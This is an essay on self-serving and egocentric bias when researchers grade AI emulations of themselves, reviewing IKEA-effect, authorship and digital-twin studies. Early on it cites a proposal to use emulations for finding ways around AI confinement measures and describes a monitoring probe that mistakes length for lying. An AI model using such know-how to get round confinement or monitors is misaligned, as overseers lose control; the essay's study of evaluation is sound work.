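# Self-serving and egocentric bias when researchers grade AI emulations of themselves

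## Why ask a researcher to grade an emulation of themselves?

An AI emulation of a researcher is a language model trained or prompted to produce the work that a particular living person would produce. Interest in such systems comes largely from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment has few experienced researchers, and some of them expect to need a lot of research quickly. If a model could do the work of a good researcher, a laboratory could run thousands of copies at once and use their output. Someone would first have to check that the copies were good, and an obvious candidate is the person the model imitates, here called the original.

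The LessWrong forum post *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, published by March 2023, gives the idea in its simplest form. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.) The post first describes mind uploading, in which sped-up copies of consenting researchers' minds might solve alignment within years or even months. Nobody can do that, so the post proposes an easier substitute, which is to fine-tune the best available language model on everything a researcher has written (continue the model's training on those texts) and repeat this whenever a better model comes out. The author expects "an incomplete but useful digital replica" and suggests uses such as finding ways around a set of confinement measures, or telling a newcomer how their simple solution to alignment could go wrong.

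A commenter under the post suggested testing these replicas by asking the emulation and the researcher the same questions, checking how far their answers differ, and having the researcher "rate how good a substitute the model is for themselves" on several dimensions. Once the researcher has written her answers, any competent person can compare them with the emulation's, but the rating is her opinion and depends on how well she can judge a copy of herself.

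There is a decent case for trusting the researcher's grades. She knows the field, and only she knows what she would have said and which ideas she tried and dropped without publishing them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, treats direct human evaluation as the baseline method and points out that researchers already have to evaluate their own work as they produce it.

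Carlsmith also gives reasons for caution. People reading a human colleague's work usually have some evidence about the process behind it, for instance that the colleague was honestly trying to get things right. That evidence is harder to get with an AI, so readers have to rely more on their own judgment of the text. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments can correct, from conceptual research, which is checked mainly by people thinking about it. The original researcher's grade would add little to a clean experimental result or a formally verified proof. It would matter most for conceptual work, where a mistaken grade could go undetected for a long time.

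A researcher who grades an emulation of herself has a stake in the result. If the laboratory runs a thousand copies of her and none of her rival, her ideas will shape the field, which gives her a reason to grade the emulation generously. She could also be biased against it if she doesn't want to be replaced. And she shares blind spots with the emulation, because a model that has learned from her writings will tend to pick up the errors in them, including ones she has never noticed.

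### Quality and fidelity

A grade on an emulation's output can measure quality or fidelity. Quality is how correct, new and useful the work is. Fidelity is how closely the work matches what the original researcher would have produced, good or bad.

Suppose a researcher is convinced that a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can detect when the model is lying. The probe scored 95% on her test set, but she has overlooked that the lies in that set were longer than the honest answers and that the probe was detecting length. When she asks her emulation for a memo on monitoring AI systems, it recommends the probe and cites the 95%. She would probably rate the memo highly both as an imitation of her and as research, although it is an excellent imitation but bad research. If the emulation had instead flagged the length problem, the memo would be better research but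 a worse imitation, and she might well mark it down for missing the point.

The usual argument for emulation depends on fidelity. In a post on the Alignment Forum, the alignment researcher johnswentworth considers simulating a group of alignment researchers and letting them solve the problem. He calls this easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", because it is "not going to do any worse than the researchers would have done". This is true only to the extent that the copies are faithful, in which case they would also make the researchers' mistakes.

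He then gives reasons to doubt that language models can supply such copies. Training a model to predict what someone writes is different from simulating the person. And the research worth asking for hasn't been written yet, so the model has to go well beyond its training text. This also makes grading harder. If the grader has never worked on the question, she has no answer of her own to compare with the memo, so she has to guess whether it is what she would have written.

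### Ten unsigned memos

For example, a researcher grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, ten unsigned research memos on the same question. Her emulation wrote four of them, colleagues wrote three, and the same underlying language model wrote the other three without any of her writings. She knows that her emulation wrote some of the memos, but not which ones.

Self-serving bias skews judgment towards a flattering view of oneself. A researcher would show it if she gave her emulation's memo an 8 because a poor memo from a copy of her would reflect badly on her. Egocentric bias skews judgment towards one's own viewpoint because that viewpoint comes to mind most easily. She would show it if she gave the memo an 8 because it starts from assumptions she already holds and skips the steps she would skip, and so seems unusually clear to her. Egocentric bias doesn't require a wish to look good, so someone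 with a low opinion of herself could still have a strong one.

Both terms describe causes inside the grader, which an experimenter can't observe directly. But an experimenter can measure how grades change when the conditions change. The label effect is the change in a grade caused by telling the grader that the work is her own, with the content held fixed. An experimenter can measure it by showing her the same memo with and without a note that her emulation wrote it. The resemblance effect is the change in a grade caused by the work's likeness to the grader's own style or ideas, with quality held fixed and no label shown. An experimenter can measure it by showing her two equally good memos, one of which uses her way of arguing, and seeing whether she prefers that one.

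As a rough piece of bookkeeping, write her grade as

$$g = q + \lambda L + \rho S + e$$

where $q$ is the quality of the memo, $L$ is 1 if she has been told the work is hers and 0 otherwise, $S$ is how much the memo resembles her own work (from 0 to 1), and $e$ is everything else. Then $\lambda$ is the label effect and $\rho$ is the strength of the resemblance effect. Either could be negative, since some people are hardest on themselves.

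Leaving the memos unsigned sets $L$ to 0, at least if she can't guess which are hers, but it doesn't change $S$, which the builders of an emulation are trying to raise. Suppose, for illustration, that $\rho$ is 2 and a new version of the emulation raises $S$ from 0.3 to 0.8. Her grades then go up by one point even though the research is no better.

Each effect could have more than one cause. A label effect might come from vanity or from a reasonable inference, since the researcher knows her own track record and so gives some credit to a system that imitates her. A resemblance effect looks egocentric, but pride could add to it if she recognises her own ideas in the memo.

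### How faithful are current imitations?

How much this matters depends partly on how closely an AI system can resemble a particular person. In the studies from 2025 and 2026, the resemblance was weaker than the word "emulation" suggests, but those studies covered survey answers, product reviews and chat, and none tested research.

The largest of these comparisons is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025). They gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions to create that person's "digital twin", then put new questions to both the people and their twins. The 19 pre-registered studies covered 164 outcomes. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did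 too.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, so the twins' accuracy of 0.748 is a modest improvement, and using the full record instead of 14 demographic facts adds almost nothing to it. The correlation improves with more information but is still weak, at about 0.20. Peng and colleagues also list "hyper-rationality" among five ways in which the twins distort the people they imitate. In a research emulation, such a distortion could lower fidelity while raising quality.

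Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how models can be so accurate while resembling the individual so little. They split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Much of the models' accuracy came from getting the averages roughly right. Guessing each question's average answer for everybody beat the language model in all four datasets they examined.

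One of those datasets had people answer the same questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could separate stable individual differences from noise. Most of the stable part was specific to how a person responds to a particular question. The model recovered about a tenth of that part, and people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Since people don't reproduce their own answers perfectly either, a model's fidelity score should be reported alongside people's consistency with themselves. Fine-tuning on human answers made the models worse at recovering this part, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on fine-tuning. Still, survey answers reveal much less about a person than a researcher's collected writings do, and it isn't clear that the result applies to models trained on those writings.

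*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models could imitate the writing style of 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was unusually consistent. Each model received a sample of a reviewer's writing and produced a new text in the same style. An imitation succeeded if a measure of stylistic distance put it as close to the sample as two texts by one author normally are. Most of the models had difficulty doing this. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by reusing sentences and phrases from the sample, far more than human authors repeat themselves. This is a concern when a researcher judges an emulation by how much it seems like her, because a memo assembled from her own old sentences would seem a lot like her.

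*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of emulation in conversation, the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats with two anonymous parties and picks the one who is really a given acquaintance. The system imitated the paper's lead author, using ten years of his messages and Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. His friends chose the system over another friend who was also imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, so the imitation could be nearly perfect or plainly inferior. The friends' remarks are more informative. Some noticed that the system overdid his habits, including his use of emojis, and one found it suspicious that it let an insult pass when he would have pushed back. A research emulation would be a poor colleague if it copied a researcher's mannerisms but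 not their willingness to disagree.

### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have had researchers blindly grade the output of emulations of themselves alongside comparable work by other people. People have rated AI versions of themselves in other settings, but the studies closest to a research setting each lack some part of this design.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set that included four by the model. Experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Dennett supplied the correct answers but didn't act as a judge. *MirrorMind* (2025) tests imitations of 200 scientists with multiple-choice questions drawn from their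 publication records, so the scientists don't need to judge anything. In *NanoResearch* (2026), three PhD researchers used a personalised research system on their own tasks and rated its output. Their ratings rose over three rounds of adaptation, but the system was an assistant that adapted to them, not an imitation of them.

The closest study is *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-generated research ideas by how much they liked them. For each researcher, *TIGER* trained one model to predict the ratings, then used that model's predictions to train a second, small model to generate ideas the researcher would like. Each researcher then compared 30 of these ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One preferred the tailored idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. Someone choosing at random would pick the tailored idea at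 least 19 times with a probability of about 10%, and at least 17 times with a probability of about 30%, so this is weak evidence that the tailoring worked.

Even a decisive win would have been hard to interpret. The generators learned what each researcher likes to read, which may differ from what she would write. The two researchers' tastes also overlapped heavily. The model trained on the second researcher's ratings put the first researcher's pairs in the right order 74.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the model trained on the first researcher's own ratings. Neither researcher compared ideas tailored to herself with ideas tailored to the other. Finally, Gu and colleagues asked "which idea do you prefer?", which a researcher can answer by picking either the better idea or the one that sounds more like her.

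## Why do people overvalue what they have made?

People also tend to value a thing more because they made it themselves, even when the result is ordinary or poor. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, named this tendency after the company whose furniture customers assemble at home. Their four experiments used cheap objects and small bids, which are very different from research memos, but unlike the studies of emulation, they directly compared makers with outsiders.

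### Boxes, origami and Lego

In the first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. Each student then bid for the box. The experimenters would draw a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much would buy the box at the drawn price. Since a bid couldn't change the price, students did best by bidding exactly what the box was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average, and the other students $0.48. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.50. The box was a standard product, so customization can't explain why the builders preferred it.

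The second experiment is closer to grading. People at a student centre folded an origami crane or frog from an instruction sheet and bid for it under the same rule. Other people then bid on the same pieces without knowing who had folded them or what the maker had bid. A third group bid on cranes and frogs folded by two experts. Makers bid $0.23 on average for their own work, while outsiders bid $0.05 for that work and $0.27 for the experts'. So the makers valued their amateur origami about as highly as outsiders valued expert origami.

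Norton and colleagues tested whether makers bid high for sentimental reasons while knowing that nobody else would want their cranes. They had 14 more students fold cranes, bid for them, and guess what the average student would bid. The bids averaged $0.19 and the guesses averaged $0.21. The students seem to have expected others to agree with them, but the sample was small, and each student may have made the egocentric mistake of using her own bid as her guess about everyone else.

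The third experiment tested whether people still overvalue what they have made after it is taken apart. Norton and colleagues gave 118 students small Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some students received a finished model, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. The students took part in pairs. Each bid on her own set and her partner's, and the higher bidder on each set bought it at the price she had offered.

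| What students did with their own set | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received it finished | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it whole bid reliably more for their own set than for their partner's. Those who built a set and then took it apart had spent longer on it and could quickly have rebuilt it, but most of that difference in bids disappeared.

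In the last experiment, 39 students worked on a storage box, and the experimenters stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average, and those who were stopped bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues conclude that work raises the value of a thing only when the work succeeds. But an unfinished box is also slightly worse, which could explain part of the gap. Students who described themselves as do-it-yourself people bid somewhat more in general, but finishing the box seemed to raise students' bids whether or not they saw themselves that way.

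These effects are fairly large for psychology. The gap between makers and outsiders was roughly 0.6 standard deviations for the first box and about 1 for the origami. But the samples were small, and builders' average bids for a storage box nearly doubled between the first experiment and the last, so the exact premiums are not very reliable. The direction of the effect is more certain, because Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth found it again in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017), and so did a team that worked with young children.

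### Effort, competence, ownership or the self

One explanation is effort justification, the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get. In a 1959 experiment, women who went through a harsh initiation to join a discussion group liked the group more than women who got in easily. But effort alone doesn't explain the Lego results. The students who built their sets and then took them apart did the most work, yet they bid about half as much as the students who only built.

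The Lego and unfinished-box results fit better with a second explanation, that a finished object gives its maker evidence of their own competence. Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012), in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, found that feelings of competence partly explained, statistically, what builders would pay. This evidence is only suggestive, because enjoying the task might make a person both feel more competent and bid more, even if feeling competent did not raise the bid.

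A third explanation is that the maker comes to see the object as hers. People generally demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. *Valuing Intellectual Property* (Buccafusco and Sprigman, 2010) cites a study in which people wanted $143 on average to sell a hunting permit but would pay only $31 for the same permit. However, students who received a finished Lego set bid only $0.06 more for it than for their partner's, which is evidence against this explanation. But a set they were given for a few minutes may not have felt like their own, so the result is stronger evidence against formal ownership as the cause than against the feeling of ownership.

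Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018) tried to separate these explanations by studying children in *When and how does labour lead to love?* Each child first rated a foam monster by choosing one of five faces, from very unhappy to very happy, then built an identical monster by sticking on its eyes and other parts. In a separate task, the child used a ready-made monster as a counter in a board game. The experimenters took care not to suggest that the child would keep either monster.

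Among 32 children aged five and six, ratings rose by 0.82 points for the monster they had built and by 0.36 for an identical one they hadn't. Playing with a ready-made monster produced no such difference. Marsh and colleagues found no reliable preference for the self-built monster in children aged three and four. They then tested another 32 five- and six-year-olds, replacing the board game with a task in which the children drew the missing parts on a picture of a monster. Drawing made the children look closely at the monster but didn't raise its rating, while building raised it by 0.94 points, against 0.13 for the identical one. So handling an object or paying attention to it doesn't seem to be enough to make children value it more than an identical one.

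In two further studies, Marsh and colleagues found that the amount of effort didn't change the size of the effect, and that ownership alone couldn't explain it. They suggest that children link what they make to their idea of themselves, which is developing at about the age when the effect appears. Their argument is mostly by elimination. Many other abilities are developing at age five, and adults could have additional reasons for liking their own work.

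Sarstedt and colleagues, by contrast, point to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". Both findings can be true. Making a thing could produce a stronger feeling of ownership than receiving it does, so the feeling would matter even if ownership alone explained little. Psychological ownership is also hard to distinguish from a link to the self, because the things people feel are most their own are often those that seem to express who they are.

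Self-expression probably matters more for research than for storage boxes. In *Exploring IKEA effect in self-expressive mass customization*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied products that customers design for themselves, and identified self-expression as the reason more choices raised the value of the result. Norton and colleagues describe how self-expression could widen the gap between the maker's valuation and an outsider's. A homeowner who covers the kitchen wall with tiles quoting Bible verses may ask more for the house because of them, while a buyer sees only tiles to remove. Similarly, a researcher who builds her memos around her own framework that no one else uses could value them more for it than other readers would.

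### Poems and paintings

Unlike assembling a box, writing a poem requires ideas. In a 2010 paper, the law professors Buccafusco and Sprigman used a haiku contest to separate the effect of making something from the effect of owning it. One group of participants, the authors, wrote haiku, and the best of every ten poems won $50. Each author could sell the chance of winning the prize while keeping the poem. The experimenters gave a second group, the owners, the chance attached to someone else's poem, which they could also sell. A third group made offers to buy these chances.

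One poem in ten wins, so an average poem's chance of winning is worth $5. Authors asked for $22.90, owners asked for $21.23 and bidders offered $10.38. The gap between owners and bidders is the endowment effect. Authors and owners did not differ reliably, so the experiment detected no additional effect of having written the poem. Letting participants see all ten competing poems didn't change the pattern.

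Buccafusco and Sprigman suspected that authors who spent only five or ten minutes writing three lines on request would not care about them. For a second study, reported in *The Creativity Effect* (2011), they recruited painting students from the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. The students entered 20 paintings in two contests of ten, each with a $100 prize for the best painting, and a member of the school's faculty judged them. Forty law students were randomly assigned to be owners or buyers. Painters and owners stated the least they would accept for their chance of winning, and buyers stated the most they would pay for it.

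| Role | Price of the chance | Estimated chance of winning | Rating of the painting's quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Painters | $74.53 | 52.8% | 8.35 |
| Owners | $40.67 | 41.9% | 5.56 |
| Buyers | $17.88 | 31.8% | 5.18 |

Painters and owners were both selling a chance to win $100, worth $10 on average, and neither would lose the painting. The owners' price therefore gives an estimate of the effect of ownership. Painters asked $34 more than owners, a difference that Buccafusco and Sprigman call the creativity effect.

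The quality ratings in the last column are more useful than the prices for thinking about how researchers grade emulations. Owners had a financial stake in the paintings but rated their quality only slightly higher than buyers did (5.56 against 5.18), so in this study ownership seems to have changed people's prices much more than their opinion of the work. Painters, however, rated the same set of paintings almost three points higher than the owners did.

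Buccafusco and Sprigman attribute most of the creativity effect to optimism. A painter who believes she has a 52.8% chance of winning $100 should ask for about $53, so her beliefs explain much of her price but leave more than $20 unexplained. Fear of regretting the sale doesn't obviously explain the rest, because painters didn't expect significantly more regret than the other participants. Painters who felt more attached to their work, or had spent more hours on it, didn't ask for higher prices. This is some evidence against effort as the cause, though a weak relationship would be hard to detect among 20 painters.

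In *Critiquing Buccafusco & Sprigman's The Creativity Effect (2011)*, the legal scholar Paul Heald finds the effect convincing within the experiment but doubts how far it extends. He objects to basing policy on so few painters. He also points out that participants only wrote down a figure, whereas a painter who wants $10,000 from a gallery has to negotiate with its owner. Negotiation corrects inflated prices in real markets, but his second objection has less force for emulations, because a researcher who grades memos alone also writes down a number without anyone arguing with her.

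A more important problem here, raised by a commenter in the same discussion, is that the painters were art students and the owners and buyers were not. Art students may value paintings more in general, or may see merits that a law student misses. In either case, some of the difference in quality ratings is not due to authorship. Having each painter rate the other paintings in her contest would have helped to settle this. Buccafusco and Sprigman acknowledge another difficulty, which is that people value their possessions more the longer they have had them, and the painters had lived with their works for much longer than the owners had.

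The painters had worked harder than the haiku writers and had chosen to do the work, but they also differed in training and in how long they had owned the result. Together, the two studies suggest that serious creative work produces an extra bias, but they don't establish which of these differences causes it.

### Choosing among one's own ideas

The prices people put on their work reflect both their opinion of it and their wish to keep it or to win. *The Creative Endowment Effect* (Kim and Newman, 2025), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, separates judgment from these wishes better. In its experiments, one person generated ideas, then that person and another each chose which to submit, and both earned rewards for submitting only high-quality ones. People submitted more weak ideas when choosing among their own than when choosing among another person's. Sentimental value is a poor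 explanation, because submitting a weak idea out of fondness went against the participant's own interest.

The effect appeared in several tasks and domains, and explicitly telling people about it didn't remove it. The simplest remedy, warning the original researcher about her bias before she starts grading, may therefore not be enough. Time did help, as people who returned to their own ideas after several months were more selective.

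Kim and Newman's summary mentions no condition that hid who had come up with the ideas. Such a condition would be hard to create in a short experiment, because people recognise what they wrote a few minutes earlier. Without it, the label effect can't be separated from the resemblance effect. After a delay of several months, a person is probably less likely to remember that an idea was hers, but she has also had time to become less attached to it and to learn more about the subject.

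Not every experiment finds that people choose badly among their own ideas. In *Creativity*, a study of how people select ideas, participants each generated six solutions to a societal problem and picked the most creative one. Another person then picked from the same six. The participants chose no better or worse than the other person did.

The two results may be compatible, because the tasks differed. Suppose someone adds two points to each of her own ideas, and an idea needs a 6 to pass. She will let through ideas that deserve a 4 or a 5, as Kim and Newman's participants seem to have done. But the extra points don't change the order of her ideas, so she still picks the best one. In the formula for a researcher's grade, the label effect $\lambda$ cancels out when she compares two items that both carry her name. If the bias works like this, a researcher could rank two memos by her emulation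 fairly well while overrating both relative to a colleague's. This assumes the bias is about the same size for all her work, which neither study establishes.

There is also evidence of a bias in the opposite direction. The research and advisory firm Advisory Board (2020) describes an experiment in which 61 undergraduates listed uses for ten household items and estimated how many of their peers had thought of something similar. The students consistently underestimated how original their ideas were. This may be an egocentric bias, in which people find an idea obvious because it came easily to them and assume that others had it too. A researcher might likewise mark down her emulation's memo for lack of novelty because she has had similar ideas for years, even if few others in her field have.

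### What is different for a researcher

A bid shows how much someone wants a thing, which can differ from how good they think it is. A parent might pay $50 to keep a child's drawing and still rate it 2 out of 10 as art. So the IKEA experiments alone couldn't show that a researcher would grade her own work too highly. The painters' quality ratings and Kim and Newman's results are better evidence, because in those cases people also appear to have judged the work too generously.

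Researchers also have standards that the origami makers lacked. They have read hundreds of papers and had referees criticise their own, while someone folding her first crane may have little idea what a good one looks like. The psychologist Piers Fleming, who commented on the painting study alongside Heald, notes that people overvalue things in this way only when the value is uncertain, and that they do so less as they gain experience. For example, people don't think their own £10 note is worth more than someone else's, and shopkeepers, who are used to trading, willingly sell their stock.

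Both points are less reassuring than they seem. A verified proof is something like the £10 note, but the value of a conceptual argument about AI alignment is at least as uncertain as that of a painting. The shopkeeper regularly learns from selling what other people will pay. People who make many things don't get the same correction unless somebody reliable judges their work afterwards. The painting students had training and presumably plenty of criticism from teachers, but on average they still gave themselves a better than even chance of beating nine others. Whether researchers are better at judging their own competence is a separate question.

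The largest difference is that the makers in all these experiments had done the work and remembered doing it, while a researcher grading her emulation's memo didn't write it. If the bias comes from the satisfaction of completing a task, she should show little of it, but if it comes from seeing something of oneself in the work, she could still overvalue a memo that argues as she would.

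## Does that overvaluation extend to work an AI produced in one's name?

Something like the IKEA effect could extend to a memo the researcher didn't write only if the memo felt like hers for some other reason.

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard theory of psychological ownership, which holds that people come to feel something is theirs by controlling it, by investing themselves in it, and by knowing it intimately. Making something usually involves all three, but a person could do some of them without making it.

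How far they apply here depends on what the researcher did for the emulation. For example, a laboratory might collect her papers and forum posts, train a model on them and send her a memo the model wrote. She would have had no control over the memo and would never have seen it. She would have put years into the papers and posts, but all before the emulation existed.

Or perhaps she spent three months helping to build the emulation, choosing which of her drafts to include and rejecting outputs she would never have written. She still didn't write the memo, but she helped make the system that did, and a good memo is evidence that she spent those months well. The IKEA effect could then apply to the emulation itself, and she might overrate the memo as a result.

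### Does AI-written text feel like one's own?

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, measured how ownership changes with the amount a person contributes. Each of 31 participants produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. They wrote one story themselves and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the others from prompts of different lengths. The ownership score averages the answers to four questions, including how responsible and how personally connected participants felt.

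| What the participant wrote | Ownership of the story (1 to 7) | Similarity between their text and the story (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 0.43 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 0.59 |
| The story itself | 6.29 | 1 |

People can feel some ownership of a text that a model wrote. But longer prompts took more effort, gave people more control over the plot and made the story more similar to what they had written, so it is hard to tell which of these caused that feeling. Ownership correlated with similarity at 0.75 and with effort at 0.66. An emulation could make the original researcher feel ownership without any effort on their part if similarity is the cause, but not if effort is.

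In a second experiment, Joshi and Vogel had 34 other people write prompts of up to 250 words, which could be longer than the story. Ownership ratings stayed between 4.5 and 4.7, compared with 6.19 for a story written alone. Ownership also correlated much more weakly with similarity and effort than in the first experiment, perhaps because the prompts differed less from one another.

In a follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) made short prompts tedious to submit, for instance by requiring people to hold down a button for up to a minute. People wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership of the stories. In a second experiment, the interface also showed AI-generated suggestions for expanding the prompt. People wrote still more but didn't feel any more ownership. Only 30 people took part in that experiment,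 but the result fits the idea that people need to contribute their own thinking and that extra words alone don't help.

A researcher who supplied only her past writings did as little work on the memo as the people who typed three words did on their stories, but the memo may resemble her work much more closely than those stories resembled their prompts. None of these experiments combined high resemblance with low effort. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, came closer. They had 30 people answer 18 questions in writing and upload five texts of their own. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on this material for half of the participants, and gave the other half output from the ordinary model but told them it was personalised too.

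Each participant then produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one, edited up to 30 words of an AI-generated one, chose one from three AI-generated options, and accepted one unchanged. When asked who each text should belong to, participants mostly named themselves for the postcard they had written and the AI for the rest. Training the model on a participant's own writing made no detectable difference.

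This suggests that a researcher who supplied only her writings would feel little ownership of the memo, but the test was weak. Each group had only 15 people, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by only about 2.4 to 1. The fine-tuning also raised the similarity between the postcards and the participant's own texts only from 0.72 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical word use. A convincing emulation might produce a stronger reaction.

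The participants also had to name an author when they published the postcards on a website. Although most felt that the AI-generated texts belonged to the AI, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned it for each type of postcard. In a second study, 96 people picked the author from a list that included the AI, and 71 credited it. So some participants in the first study may have left the AI out only because they didn't think of naming it. Still, people can put their name to a text without feeling that it is theirs, so a researcher's reputation could depend on her emulation's memos even if she feels no ownership of them.

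Chi and colleagues tested a case in which a language model put people's own ideas into words. They had 470 people reflect on the past year in a guided exercise. Some then wrote three personal goals, and the others received three goals that the model had written from their reflections. The model's goals scored 2.26 standard deviations higher on a checklist of qualities such as being specific and measurable. But the people who received them felt less ownership of their goals and rated them as less important, each by more than one standard deviation. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of the others.

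Using a person's own material was therefore not enough to make her value the result. If researchers react similarly, they might undervalue an emulation's memo, at least when they had no part in producing it. But a goal's importance is different from its quality. For example, a researcher could rate her emulation's proposal an 8 and never pursue it.

### Preferring the AI's version of one's own opinion

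The people in these experiments felt distant from AI-written text, but they didn't necessarily think it was bad. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that people usually preferred a model's statement of their opinion to the one they had written.

In one study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models then received the rating, the list or the paragraph, and wrote its own version. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then said which paragraph they preferred for communicating that opinion. They preferred the AI's paragraph in 63.0% of the 4,503 cases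 and their own in 15.7%, and had no strict preference in the rest.

The IKEA effect would push in the opposite direction, since the writers had worked on their own paragraphs and mostly accepted the AI's without changes. They may still have given their own some extra credit, but not enough to outweigh the difference in quality. Other raters, who didn't know where the paragraphs came from, found the AI's clearer and much more informative.

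The writers' reasons matter more for emulation because they include judgments about fidelity. In 52.1% of the cases where writers preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. But blind readers thought the AI's paragraphs came from people with somewhat more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confidence (by 7.8 points), and most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. A majority also preferred the AI's paragraph even when the model had received only the agreement rating and had to make up the reasons. These findings weigh against the charitable explanation that the model found words for what the writers had meant but couldn't express.

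So at least some writers probably mistook a good statement of roughly their view for an accurate one. The same mistake would be a serious problem when a researcher grades her emulation's fidelity. If she is unsure whether a new method works and her emulation writes a memo arguing clearly and confidently that it does, she might call the memo a better expression of her view than anything she has written, even though it leaves out her doubts. Warning her may not help. In a follow-up study, Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but the warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it.

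This study differs from blind grading in two important ways. The writers knew which paragraph the AI had written, so the study can't show which they would have chosen without knowing. They could also edit the AI's paragraph, which a researcher grading finished memos can't do. They edited it in only 23% of cases and mostly made small changes, so the work of editing can't explain much of the preference. But being able to edit the text still gave them some control over it, and leaving it unchanged was a way of approving it.

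The preference might also be weaker among researchers, who write for a living. AI assistance changed readers' impressions most when a writer's own paragraph was weak, so a researcher who already writes clearly has less to gain from a model's version.

### Ratings of one's own digital twin

Some developers of digital twins ask people how well their twins imitate them. *CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated speed dating with 551 AI agents, using data from real speed-dating events. It reports that people rated their own twins' behaviour 5.6 out of 7 for accuracy and agreed with 74% of the twins' choices.

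These figures alone don't show that the twins are accurate. A person would also give her twin a high rating if it were a more charming version of her, or if it behaved as almost anyone would at a speed-dating event. The postcard experiment shows how large this last effect could be. People who were told that generic postcards were personalised rated them 4.20 out of 7 for using words and phrases they themselves usually use. Real fine-tuning raised this rating to only 5.07.

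The agreement rate also needs a baseline. If a person and her twin each turn down 80% of dates at random, they will agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), so 74% might be only slightly better than chance. Agreeing with a choice after seeing it is also easier than making the same choice independently. Peng and colleagues compared twins' answers with answers that people had given separately and found only a weak resemblance.

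A better test would show each person her own AI twin and a stranger's, and describe both as hers. Only the difference between her two ratings would be evidence that her twin had captured something specific to her. Similarly, a memo that a researcher says sounds like her might sound like any competent person in her field.

### Marking AI work down

An emulation's memo is also written by an AI, and many people judge a text less favourably for that. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers compare texts written by people with texts written by models of that time. Some crowdworkers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often they preferred the text that a person had actually written.

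| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuading | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

People slightly preferred the AI's texts when nothing was labeled, but once labels were added, they preferred whichever text they believed a person had written. Swapping the labels left the texts unchanged, so the labels clearly had an effect, and it was large. Zhu and colleagues suspect that "human ego" is partly responsible, because people don't want to give up their creative superiority, but didn't test this.

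Experts may react less strongly to AI authorship. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked people with relevant research expertise to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some received abstracts written by researchers and others AI-generated ones, and only some people in each group knew the source. Knowing that an abstract was AI-generated only slightly changed how people edited it. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source were about equally willing to accept both kinds.

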